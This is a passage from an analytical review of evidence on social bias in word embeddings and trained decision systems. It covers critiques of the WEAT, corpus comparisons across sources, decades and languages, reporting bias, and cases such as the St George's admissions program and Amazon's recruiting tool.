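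Valentini and colleagues then trained embeddings on all the words of Wikipedia in random order, which preserved the word counts but destroyed every real association. Common words still came out as male, with large effect sizes for words that appeared more than about 10,000 times. When they instead calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) directly from the counts, they found only a slight male skew, with no clear dependence on frequency. The strong male skew of common words in the shuffled text therefore came from the embedding method.

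For *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" until about 10,000 uses of the word remained. The remaining sentences were no different on average, but in the GloVe embedding "war" and "battle" now looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" looked more male than "wrestler". The deletions were extreme, making "he" over a thousand times rarer, so ordinary differences in frequency should distort the results less.

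### A different measure

As a replacement for the WEAT, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a word vector w it is

β(w; b) = w · b

Here b is essentially the gender direction, scaled to length 1. Unlike cosine similarity, the RIPA does not divide by the length of w. Under ideal conditions, the RIPA of a word in a skip-gram embedding is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the word is to appear near "man" than near "woman". The researchers could therefore compare the gender association in the embedding with the one expected from the text alone. The table gives the average strength of the gender association, ignoring its direction, for an embedding trained on Wikipedia.

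| Words | Predicted from the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 164 gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 from stereotyped analogies, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 random common words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

In the text itself, the stereotyped words were already twice as gendered as random words. The embedding nearly doubled that association. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to the neighbours that words share.

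The size of this increase is uncertain because it depends on two constants that the researchers had to estimate, and because they took the stereotyped words from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in another embedding. Words chosen because they looked gendered in one embedding will tend to look gendered in the next. The results also varied by word. "Nurse" became far more female, while "doctor", contrary to the stereotype, leaned slightly female in both the text and the embedding.

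### Rare names and unpleasant words

Word frequency is a particular problem for the finding about race. For *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec embedding on a sample from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran the WEAT on each copy, using the original lists of names and of pleasant and unpleasant words.

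The test's scores correlated with some measures related to prejudice in the expected direction and with others in the opposite direction. Areas with higher anti-Black scores had more anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and in people's reports of their own feelings, with a correlation of 0.23 in both cases. But they also had less racial resentment (−0.19), less opposition to affirmative action (−0.23) and less residential segregation (−0.19).

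The researchers then controlled for how often the Black names on the list appeared relative to the white ones. The five associations now ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

Van Loon and colleagues explain the pattern with two known facts. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together. A rare name can therefore appear near unpleasant words even if nobody has written anything unpleasant about people who have it. Black names are rare on Twitter in places where few Black people live, so those places get a high anti-Black score.

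Van Loon and colleagues claim that name frequency explains all the correlations, which is slightly too strong. The correlation for segregation was −0.12 after controlling for name frequency, the same as with ordinary demographic controls. More importantly, they studied differences between areas, not the overall association that Caliskan and colleagues found in a web crawl. Name frequency could still have contributed to that result. Van Loon and colleagues cite a 2021 study, co-written by Caliskan, in which the measured bias against minority names was highly correlated with how often the names appeared.

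Another method gives the original finding some support. The main measure in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (Wang, Xue and Greenwald, 2019) did not use embeddings. (Greenwald co-invented the IAT.) The researchers took sentences from English Wikipedia and Twitter that contained both a listed name and a pleasant or unpleasant word, and used a program to classify each one's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Sentences with European-American names were more positive on average. A name's rarity should not lower this average, but the sentiment program was itself trained on text and might have been biased against some names.

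When sentences named the groups directly, the preference reversed to favour African Americans. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what people are willing to say openly, and object that the WEAT mixes explicit and implicit attitudes. If they are right, the WEAT resembles the IAT less closely than its name suggests.

### Short lists and unstable numbers

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argued that the WEAT creates false confidence by averaging too early. Each word's score is a mean of several cosine similarities, but the test treats it as a single observation and so ignores the variation among them.

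They illustrated this with simulated data that contained no bias. For 16 target words and 16 attribute words, they drew 256 cosines at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. They picked out one unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value, then ran 10,000 more simulations and reported that about 38 per cent gave an effect size at least as extreme.

That figure doesn't fit the simulation they describe. With those settings, each word's score has a standard deviation of 0.04, and an effect size of 1.27 between two groups of eight should occur in fewer than one sample in a hundred. A permutation test keeps false alarms rare when words vary independently, as they do in the simulation. Real words do not vary independently, which is a better reason for concern. "Wedding" and "marriage" are close in any embedding, so a list that includes both contains less information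 than its length suggests.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also objected that most studies lack control words, and this objection is stronger. They added neutral words and ordinary human attributes, then fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate distances for each target word and for the group as a whole. The ranges of plausible values were wide. In a Reddit embedding, they found no systematic difference for the maths and arts test. In Google News and GloVe, religious and racial group words were no closer to their own stereotypes than to those of other groups.

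Even for flowers and insects, the differences from neutral words were very small, though few people would doubt that text describes flowers more favorably. The large effect sizes reported in 2017 evidently rest on small differences in cosine. Small differences can still be real, and the researchers' way of comparing overlapping ranges, which they call crude, may miss some. They also did not retest the finding about names, because their racial lists used words such as "black" and "caucasian" instead.

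The average gender score that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported for occupations, 0.08, is unstable in a different way, because it depends on how many numbers represent each word. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings of different sizes on the same Wikipedia articles. The score shrank towards zero as the embeddings grew, and it varied more with their size than with the choice of corpus. But the ranking of occupations from male to female stayed fairly stable in embeddings with at least 128 numbers per word.

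Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for the tendency of word vectors to cluster in one part of the space. In their GloVe embedding, the average cosine between two random words was 0.19, when it should be close to zero. They evened out the variation across all directions and repeated the ten original tests on seven models, some much newer than GloVe. More than 30 per cent of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell. Ethayarajh and colleagues had concluded that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but Ono and colleagues found that it can also underestimate it.

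### Does a biased embedding make a biased program?

Much of the concern about embeddings came from their use in other software. Researchers who tried to remove bias from embeddings generally assumed that a better WEAT score would mean fairer software. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption on hundreds of trained models.

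In one study, researchers trained an embedding, measured its bias with the WEAT, and used the embedding to build a program for a practical task. They then made the embedding more or less biased and repeated the process. They did this either by removing some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences before training, or by moving the vectors closer together or further apart after training.

One task was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased program does worse on sentences in which "she" is a farmer than on those in which "he" is. The other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers measured gaps between groups in precision (the share of the program's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). They used word2vec and fastText embeddings; fastText also builds vectors from parts of words.

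| Task and type of bias | Correlation between WEAT and bias in the program |
|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive when they moved vectors and negative when they removed sentences |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | Never positive; moderate and negative for precision with fastText |
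| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Positive only for recall with fastText after removing sentences; negative for precision with word2vec |

With unmodified fastText embeddings, the English program's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women. With unmodified word2vec embeddings, it was 4 points lower. The researchers had trained both embeddings on the same tweets, so the direction of the gap depended on the embedding method.

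Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, replied that the tests of embeddings and of programs often measured different stereotypes. A word list about maths and the arts need not predict how a program treats doctors and secretaries. When they repeated the experiment with words taken from each task's own test data, the WEAT and a second measure of bias in embeddings correlated moderately to highly with some measures of bias in the programs, but little or not at all with others. Mismatched words may therefore explain part of the original result, but not all of it.

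Researchers have since studied the same question in large language models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured bias in the same way in pretrained models and in the tasks people gave them, and found that it can carry over. This is a reason to doubt that the earlier failures show that embedding bias is harmless. A program has many other parts that can strengthen, weaken or outweigh the bias it gets from the embedding.

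Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommended the WEAT for studying bias in human texts, but Valentini and colleagues, and van Loon and colleagues, found it misleading for that purpose.

### Which findings survive

The analogies have lost most of their value as evidence. They can still illustrate an association, but another method has to establish it.

The link that embeddings show between gender and occupations has held up best against criticism. It correlates with labour statistics, which are an outside source, so this evidence does not depend on the WEAT's effect sizes or p-values. Word frequency alone would be unlikely to order 50 jobs by their share of women. The counts from Wikipedia also contain stereotyped associations before anyone trains an embedding.

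The finding about names is weaker because some of the effect may reflect how rarely African-American names appear in text, rather than what people write about those who have them. Repeating the original test with names matched for frequency would help separate these explanations. Until then, the smaller race effect in Google News is poor evidence that journalists are less prejudiced than other writers.

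The data-selection reading claims that better-chosen text would have avoided the flaw, and doubts about these findings don't necessarily support that claim. A test that can miss real stereotypes as well as detect ones that aren't there can't establish it, because a low score on a carefully chosen corpus might also be wrong. Choosing better sentences also wouldn't have prevented the male lean in shuffled Wikipedia, which had no meaningful sentences left.

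Names are a partial exception. If they score badly because they are rare, a corpus that mentions Black Americans more often should improve their scores, as the data-selection reading predicts. That would correct a skew in who gets written about, but it would not remove contempt from the text or the association between women and nursing, which involves some of the most common words in English.

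## Corpus choice or human culture: studies that compare texts

Most of the embedding evidence so far comes from English text written in the same few decades. A better test of the two readings is to apply the same measure to different texts.

If a prejudiced association comes from the builder's choice of data, some ordinary source the builder could have used should lack it, or a small set of bad documents should turn out to cause it. If the association is inherited from human culture, it should appear in conversation as well as in print, in other decades and languages, and about as strongly in a random selection of documents as in the whole collection.

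Weakening an association by deleting documents doesn't by itself favour either corpus choice or human culture as the explanation. Every association in an embedding comes from some set of documents, so deleting enough of the right ones will always weaken it. The relevant question is whether a careful person would have left those documents out of the corpus to begin with.

### Deleting articles from the New York Times

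Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked out how much each document in a corpus adds to the corpus's score on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They used 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and, separately, about 29,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. They mainly tested whether science words lie closer to male words and arts words closer to female ones. The effect size was 1.14 in the Times.

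The obvious method is to delete one article, retrain the embedding and run the test again, but nobody can do that 1.4 million times. Two training runs on identical text also give slightly different scores, which would hide the effect of a single article. The researchers found a shortcut in GloVe's table of word counts, which is the sum of small tables, one for each article. Subtracting an article's table gives the counts without it. The new vector for word i is then roughly

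w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − (1/V) Hᵢ⁻¹ [gᵢ(without the article) − gᵢ(with the article)]

Here wᵢ is the old vector and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The gradient gᵢ gives the direction in which the fitting error for that word rises fastest, and how fast. Hᵢ describes how sharply the error curves around the old vector, which determines how far the vector has to move to fit the new counts. The formula treats the rest of the embedding as fixed, so each word needs only a small calculation, and only the test words that occur in the article need one at all. The article's contribution to the bias is

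ΔB = B(w) − B(w̃)

where B is the WEAT effect size. A positive value means that the article strengthens the stereotype.

To check the estimates, the researchers deleted whole sets of articles and retrained the model. The predicted and actual scores agreed almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985).

Nearly all the articles made almost no difference, but a few made a large one. Deleting the 1,000 most stereotyped articles from the Times, 0.07 per cent of the total, reversed the direction of the effect. Deleting the top 10,000 also cut the effect size in a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11, although the researchers had picked the articles using GloVe. In Simple English Wikipedia, ten articles accounted for 40 per cent of the effect. Removing articles did not make the embeddings noticeably worse at ordinary analogies.

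These numbers make data selection look more successful than the articles themselves suggest. Many of the articles that strengthened the stereotype were obituaries of male astronomers and engineers, and one, headed "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", listed almost nobody but men. An editor would not call these bad journalism, and a blocklist would not catch them. The article that did most to weaken the stereotype was about the risks of hormone therapy, and it ranked ahead of one about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy. Evidently, articles about women as patients can lower the measured bias, as can articles about women as scientists.

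So many astronomers appear because "astronomy" was the rarest science word on the list. A few articles can move a rare word's vector a long way, and Brunet and colleagues warn that this leaves the WEAT open to manipulation. The test's fragility therefore explains some of the large drop, but not all of it, because the science and arts words also shifted as expected when the researchers measured them along a gender direction instead.

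The random deletions got less attention but bear more directly on the two readings. The researchers removed six random sets of 10,000 articles from the Times, and none of these deletions changed the score significantly. A slightly different collection of New York Times articles would therefore have produced the same stereotype. To avoid it, the researchers had to search for particular articles, using a test for that one stereotype and an embedding that had already learned it.

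### Tweets, medical papers and talking to toddlers

News articles may be a poor choice of training text. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, ran five gender tests on embeddings trained on text from four sources: Google News, 400 million tweets, biomedical papers from PubMed, and GAP, a small set of Wikipedia passages chosen to contain equal numbers of male and female pronouns. They expected plenty of bias in the news and tweets, and far less in the other two sources.

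Google News showed significant bias on all five tests, while Twitter showed it on only one, the association of men with careers and women with family. Their reputations would suggest the reverse. The researchers suspect that odd spellings and hashtags on Twitter split up the signal, making the bias harder to detect but not smaller.

In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked beyond the usual web text and assembled seven corpora totalling more than 65 million words. These included what children (average age about three) said to their parents, what parents said back, telephone calls between adults in 1990 and 1991, old books, and film and television scripts. They trained an embedding on each corpus and tested whether it associated women with home, the arts, reading and good things, and men with work, science, maths and bad things.

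The table compares results on two of the tests from these studies. The first five rows are from Chaloner and Maldonado, and the rest are from Charlesworth and colleagues. A positive number means an association in the stereotyped direction, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Corpus | Men–work, women–home or family | Men–science, women–arts |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1.37* | 1.25* |
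| Twitter | 1.31* | 0.74 |
| Medical papers, 2-word window | −0.42 | −0.98 |
| Medical papers, 30-word window | 0.67 | −0.37 |
| Wikipedia with balanced pronouns | 1.44* | 0.71 |
| Young children's speech | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Parents' speech to children | −0.13 | 0.68 |
| Children's books | 1.05* | 0.69 |
| Children's films and television | 0.97* | −0.44 |
| Adults' telephone calls | 1.07* | 0.91* |
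| Adults' books | 1.09* | 0.90* |
| Adults' films and television | 0.69 | −0.11 |

The two studies use different word lists, so small differences between their results aren't meaningful. But the association between women and the arts is less consistent than the one between women and home. It is positive in only eight of the twelve rows, and significant in three of those eight, while the association between women and home is positive in ten.

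Of the texts in the table, medical papers make the best case for data selection, but not a strong one. Their score on the career test was −0.42 or 0.67 depending on how many neighbouring words the program counted, so changing that setting moved the score more than most changes of corpus do. On another test, which compared maths with the arts, they scored −1.40 when the program counted fewer neighbouring words, meaning that maths words lay closer to women. This is more likely to be because the words have other meanings in medicine, where "calculus" can be a kidney stone and "novel" usually means "new", than because doctors think of maths as feminine.

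The Wikipedia passages in GAP give men and women equal space, which makes them a test of one simple remedy. The career effect was 1.44, slightly higher than in Google News. GAP is so small that it lacks six of the eight maths words, which makes some of its other results worthless, but it lacks only two of the sixteen career and family words. Mentioning women as often as men apparently doesn't help if the passages still describe them in different settings.

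The most interesting exception is parents' everyday speech to small children, which seems to lack the most common stereotype in the table. Charlesworth and colleagues point out that most of the speakers were mothers at home, who might well say "mommy needs to work" or "daddy comes home soon". The same parents still showed the usual bias about science and the arts.

The researchers' conclusion that gender stereotypes are pervasive in every corpus is too strong. Only eight of their 28 separate results were significant, and neither collection of film and television scripts showed a significant effect when they pooled the four tests. Their main evidence is that 24 of the 28 results pointed in the expected direction, far more than chance would produce, and that the pooled effect was 0.57. One of the four associations also favours women, linking them with good things. *Biased Embeddings from Wild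 Data* (2018), which used longer word lists, found no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names, so this association may depend on the choice of words.

Prystawski and colleagues (2022) found some support for the results from children's speech without training an embedding on it. They took 4,875 conversations between North American children aged one to five and their caretakers, and counted which words people used more with girls or with boys, and which words girls or boys used more themselves. These differences correlated strongly with the gender associations in embeddings built from news and web pages. Choosing wholesome texts might even strengthen the bias, since *Gender in Children's Books* found that many popular books for children under six express gender stereotypes more strongly than adult fiction does.

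### A century of American English

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compares texts in the same language from different decades. It uses nine existing embeddings, each built from books and other American text from one decade of the twentieth century, and compares them with the US census. Its measure averages the vectors for words such as "she" and "woman" into one point and those for male words into another, then finds which point an occupation is nearer to.

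In every decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, occupations with more women lay closer to the female words. The relationship between an occupation's score and its share of women also stayed about the same, so a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12 per cent female in any decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average occupation's score moved steadily towards neutral as women entered more of these jobs.

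The researchers also compared Google News with census data for 2015. Jobs held equally by men and women had no measurable lean toward either gender. This is reassuring given the criticisms of the WEAT, because a badly skewed measure would have made even these jobs look gendered. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.68 (r² = 0.46), and lower than the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues reported for their 50 occupations.

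Garg and colleagues concluded that the embedding follows human stereotypes more closely than it follows actual employment. They put crowdworkers' ratings of occupations from the Bolukbasi study into one regression with the census figures. The ratings still predicted the embedding's lean (p < 0.00001), while the census figures no longer added anything significant (p > 0.2).

That may be right, but the comparison somewhat favored the crowdworkers' ratings. They rated the word itself, whereas the census counts people in an official category that may match the word badly. In a regression, a noisier measure tends to look less important than a cleaner one, even if both matter. The safer conclusion is that the text contains something about these jobs that the census doesn't record, and that people who rate stereotypes pick up on it too.

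Someone who trained a model on text from the 1990s would have got a weaker overall association between these occupations and men than someone who used text from the 1950s. But the newer text was less biased mainly because American working life had changed, and the association was present in every decade's text. Some stereotypes changed instead of fading. In 1910 the adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate", and in 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional".

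### Twenty-five languages

Lewis and Lupyan (2020) tested whether the association between women and family varies across languages, and whether speakers' own associations vary with it. They used Implicit Association Test (IAT) results on careers and family from 657,335 people in 39 countries. For the main language of each country, they measured the same association in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and on film and television subtitles.

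People in countries whose languages had a stronger association tended to have a stronger implicit association themselves. The correlation was 0.48 across 25 languages for Wikipedia and 0.50 across 20 languages for subtitles. These figures are rough because there were so few languages (the 95 per cent interval for Wikipedia runs from 0.11 to 0.74). All participants took the IAT in English, which should have made a link with their own language harder to find.

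The association did not correlate reliably with how strongly people said, when asked directly, that they linked men and women with careers and family (0.34 for Wikipedia and −0.08 for subtitles). Either the text reflects something people don't report, or two questions on a seven-point scale were too crude to detect a correlation.

In a second test, which they preregistered, the researchers compared British and American English on 31 other associations, such as rich with beautiful. Associations that were stronger in British text than in American text tended to be stronger in British people too, and vice versa. The correlation was modest (r = 0.3), but it makes the main result less likely to be peculiar to one stereotype.

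None of this shows whether language teaches people stereotypes or merely records them. Lewis and Lupyan looked at grammar, which changes slowly and doesn't depend on what a writer wants to say. A Spanish leaflet urging men to become nurses still has to use a masculine or feminine word for "nurse". Speakers of languages with more pairs like "waiter" and "waitress" tended to have stronger implicit associations (r = 0.57). Grammatical gender itself made no reliable difference. This seems at odds with a study of 45 languages that Young (2020) reported for the British Psychological Society in *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders*.

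The match matters more than its cause when choosing between the two readings. Wikipedia and film subtitles are very different kinds of writing, but on average they contained the career association at about the same strength. Its strength varied between languages, partly in line with how strongly their speakers held the same association. This is what one would expect if text takes on the habits of a culture, and it counts against any claim that a stereotype has the same strength in every human language.

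### When the text misreports the world

Text seemed to reflect jobs and opinions fairly well in the studies so far, but it can misrepresent how often things happen. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compared how often people write about things with how often those things happen, using counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Motorcycles crash several hundred times as often as planes per mile travelled, but plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

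Reporting bias is people's tendency to leave out what the reader already knows and dwell on what is surprising or important to them. It varies with the kind of writing, since a sports page and a gossip magazine overstate different things. A program that treated how often text mentions an event as how often it happens would greatly overestimate murder and underestimate breathing.

Reporting bias complicates both readings. It appears in ordinary text by sensible people, as the inheritance reading predicts, but it isn't a prejudice. It also doesn't result from poor data selection, and collecting ten times as much text of the same kind wouldn't remove it. If outsiders write about a group mainly when something goes wrong, the group could end up close to unpleasant words without much hostility from anyone.

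However, a system doesn't always have to absorb the distortion, because people often imply what they don't state. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which implies that people normally have two. Indirect evidence like this can lead embeddings to place "nurse" closer to women, as Bolukbasi and colleagues noted, even though few writers type "female nurse".

Later work on language models is mixed but mostly encouraging. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models judged common but unspoken things better than the raw text would suggest, yet overestimated very rare ones even more than the text overrepresents them. Colour is a convenient test because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) confirmed that writers give a colour less often for objects that have only one typical colour. *Do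 ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones, such as GPT-3, overcame some of the skew in their training text, which smaller ones had amplified.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube and found a distortion that involves a stereotype. Women were younger than men on every platform, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. Among celebrities whose true ages were known, the gap was 6.5 years on IMDb and 3.3 on Wikipedia.

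The celebrity figures could accurately reflect an unfair industry. If studios stop casting actresses at 40, a complete film database will show young women. The census comparison is stronger evidence of distortion. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every census year the researchers checked, while Google's images of those occupations showed the men as older. The researchers could match the images to the census only by industry, because the figures they needed did not exist for individual occupations.

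In text, the researchers measured how strongly the language model GPT-2 Large associated 3,495 social categories, from "intern" to "chairman of the board", with gender and age. Categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. The pictures are better evidence, because the gender and age directions inside a model can overlap for reasons that have little to do with age, but eight other models gave similar results.

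Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations under men's and women's names. It made the women 1.6 years younger on average and gave them about 11 months less experience. When it scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, especially if they were men. People also pick up the association. Participants searched Google for a picture of someone in an occupation, then guessed the age of its workers. Those who chose a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years younger than those who chose a man. If people write and hire accordingly, the next corpus will contain the same error.

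This association is factually wrong, so a program that learned it can't be defended as having merely learned the facts. Choosing a different website wouldn't have helped much, since the gap appeared on all of them. This is the clearest case here of a widely shared human error that even a careful builder would have collected with the data.

### What better-chosen text could have avoided

Brunet's deletions show that a builder could have reduced the link between men and science, but not that an ordinary corpus would lack it. The random deletions suggest that most samples of the Times would have it. In other kinds of text, though, the link is weak enough to make data selection a credible explanation. It was not significant on Twitter, and it was reversed in both sets of film and television scripts. A builder choosing freely among English texts in 2016 could plausibly have ended up with much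 less of it.

The link between women and home or family is harder to avoid. It remained when pronouns were balanced and when the language changed, and it appeared in both tweets and century-old books. Associations between occupations and gender lasted through nine decades, weakening only as the jobs themselves changed. Inheritance from human culture is the better explanation for these associations, provided the claim is only that a system trained on a large, ordinary body of text will very probably pick them up. Narayanan's "inevitably" is too strong, since the parents who talked to their toddlers about mommy's work are a counterexample.

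Each of those exceptions had drawbacks as training data. The parents' speech comes to under six million words, compared with 100 billion in Google News. The medical papers are plentiful, but an embedding in which "calculus" means a kidney stone is little use in a search engine. Scripts of films and television for adults look more promising, since neither association in the table was significant there. But Henderson and colleagues had found about as much hate speech in film dialogue as on Twitter, so switching to scripts to avoid the associations might have introduced hate speech.

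These studies mostly concern gender, so they can't settle whether contempt for a racial group is as hard to avoid. It might be easier, because contempt is often explicit and its share of the text varies enormously between sources, as the gap between political arguments on Reddit and technical support for Ubuntu showed. A filter can catch a slur, but it would find nothing to remove in an obituary of an astronomer.

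## Image and decision systems: copied judgements, missing groups and amplified patterns

Systems that sort job applicants or photographs usually learn from data in which a person has deliberately judged each case. This makes it easier to see where a flaw came in than with ordinary text such as obituaries, from which a computer can learn to associate men with astronomy though nobody wrote them for that purpose.

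People often blame such flaws on "biased data", a phrase that covers faults needing different remedies. A program may copy unfair judgements. It may fail on a group that rarely appears in its training data, even if every label is correct. It may also exaggerate a pattern that the data record accurately.

### An admissions program that matched its selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, decided that a computer could take over the slow work of reading applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose candidates for interview, then wrote a program to mimic the process. He also hoped to make it more consistent. In 1979 the program and the human selectors scored the same applicants, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection, the stage at which the school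 rejected about three quarters of applicants.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average.

Two senior lecturers reported the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. In 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin.

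Lowry and Macpherson argued that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". Their evidence was a correlation of 90 to 95 per cent between the program's scores and the selectors' gradings. IEEE Spectrum describes this as agreement in 90 to 95 per cent of cases, which is different, because two sets of scores can be highly correlated and still lead to different decisions about whom to interview.

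Neither version of the figure proves that the program treated the 60 applicants no worse than the selectors would have. Sixty is only 3 per cent of 2,000, so a program could treat all of them worse and still match the selectors 95 per cent of the time.

The origin of the penalties is better evidence. In an internal review, colleagues questioned the weights for name and birthplace, and Franglen told them he had derived the rules from data on earlier admissions. The Commission concluded in its report, quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors".

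The school had not noticed because its students were fairly mixed. Younge explains in *Figure it out* (1995) that many candidates whom the program had marked down got good exam results and entered through clearing, which British universities use to fill leftover places each summer. Of the school's non-Caucasian entrants, 37 per cent had come through clearing, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasian entrants.

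About 12 per cent of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster, another London medical school. Selectors at other schools may well have discriminated more, but they left no program that an investigator could examine.

Franglen set the weights in the St George's program by hand, adjusting them until its scores matched the selectors'. Some later accounts still treat it as an early case of machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), for example, calls the old admission files the program's training data. A training procedure adjusts weights automatically, but the case still shows what happens when builders measure success by agreement with past decisions. It differs from machine learning in that somebody at St George's had to write a rule that sorted names into Caucasian and non-Caucasian, and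 colleagues who looked at the program could find that rule.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that from 2014 a team at Amazon built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned their weights from résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to the company over ten years.

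By 2015 Amazon's team had realised that its recruiting tool did not treat men and women equally when rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the programs ignore the terms it had found, but it couldn't be sure that they would not rely on other stand-ins for sex. It eventually shut the project down, partly because the tool was returning results almost at random. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

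The usual explanation is that most of the résumés came from men. Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union makes a version of this argument in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, where she writes that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce.

A male majority in the data is enough to make a tool that scores resemblance penalise the word "women's". It would not be enough if the tool instead learned to predict whom Amazon hired. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires one in ten of each. Women then make up 10 per cent of both those hired and those rejected, so the word "women's" is equally common in both groups and does not help the program predict who was hired. The program would penalise the word only if the company had hired women less often than men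 with similar résumés.

Amazon never published what its tool was trained to predict. The tool may have copied unfair hiring decisions, or it may have penalized applicants for being unlike most past applicants. Training it on more résumés from women would help with the second problem but do little about the first.

### When prejudiced records favour the other side

A program trained on prejudiced managers' records does not have to reproduce their prejudice. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows this with a standard economic model of discrimination.

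In a simple example with invented numbers, a manager reads each applicant's file, then interviews them and scores the interview from 1 to 10. Nobody records the score. Within both the white and Black groups of applicants, every score is equally common, and applicants with higher scores make better workers. The manager hires white applicants who score at least 5 but requires at least 8 from Black applicants. As a result, the white employees have an average score of 7.5 and the Black employees 9.

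A program trained on these files to predict whom the manager hired will learn to prefer white applicants. If it is trained instead to predict how well employees worked, it will learn that Black employees do better than white employees with the same file, and it will recommend more Black applicants than an unprejudiced manager would have hired. The paper calls this bias reversal, which happens because the performance records cover only the people the manager hired.

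The result depends on a fair measure of performance. If the same manager writes the staff reviews and marks Black employees down, the program learns the prejudice from the reviews. Many employers have no better measure, so bias reversal may be uncommon in practice. It is still a good reason to reject "bias in, bias out" as a general law, and to ask what a program is predicting before asking how many people from each group its data includes.

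### Annotators and Black American dialect

A program that copies people's judgements can be unfair even when those people bear little ill will. Social media companies train programs to detect hate speech using posts that paid annotators have labelled. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that in several widely used collections, annotators had labelled tweets as offensive more often when the tweets contained features of African American English. Many Black Americans speak this dialect, which uses some words in a friendly way that outsiders take as insults.

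Programs trained on these labels learned the association and were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in the dialect, or tweets by self-identified African Americans, as other tweets. In one collection, a program flagged about 46 per cent of the dialect tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9 per cent of such tweets in English more typical of white users. These were errors by the annotators' own standard, so the program had done more than copy their judgements.

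Sap and colleagues then asked new annotators to judge tweets, and told some of them each tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. The annotators who were told this were less likely to call the dialect tweets offensive. This suggests that many of the original labels were given because annotators didn't know who was speaking, although some of the informed annotators may also have held back for fear of looking prejudiced.

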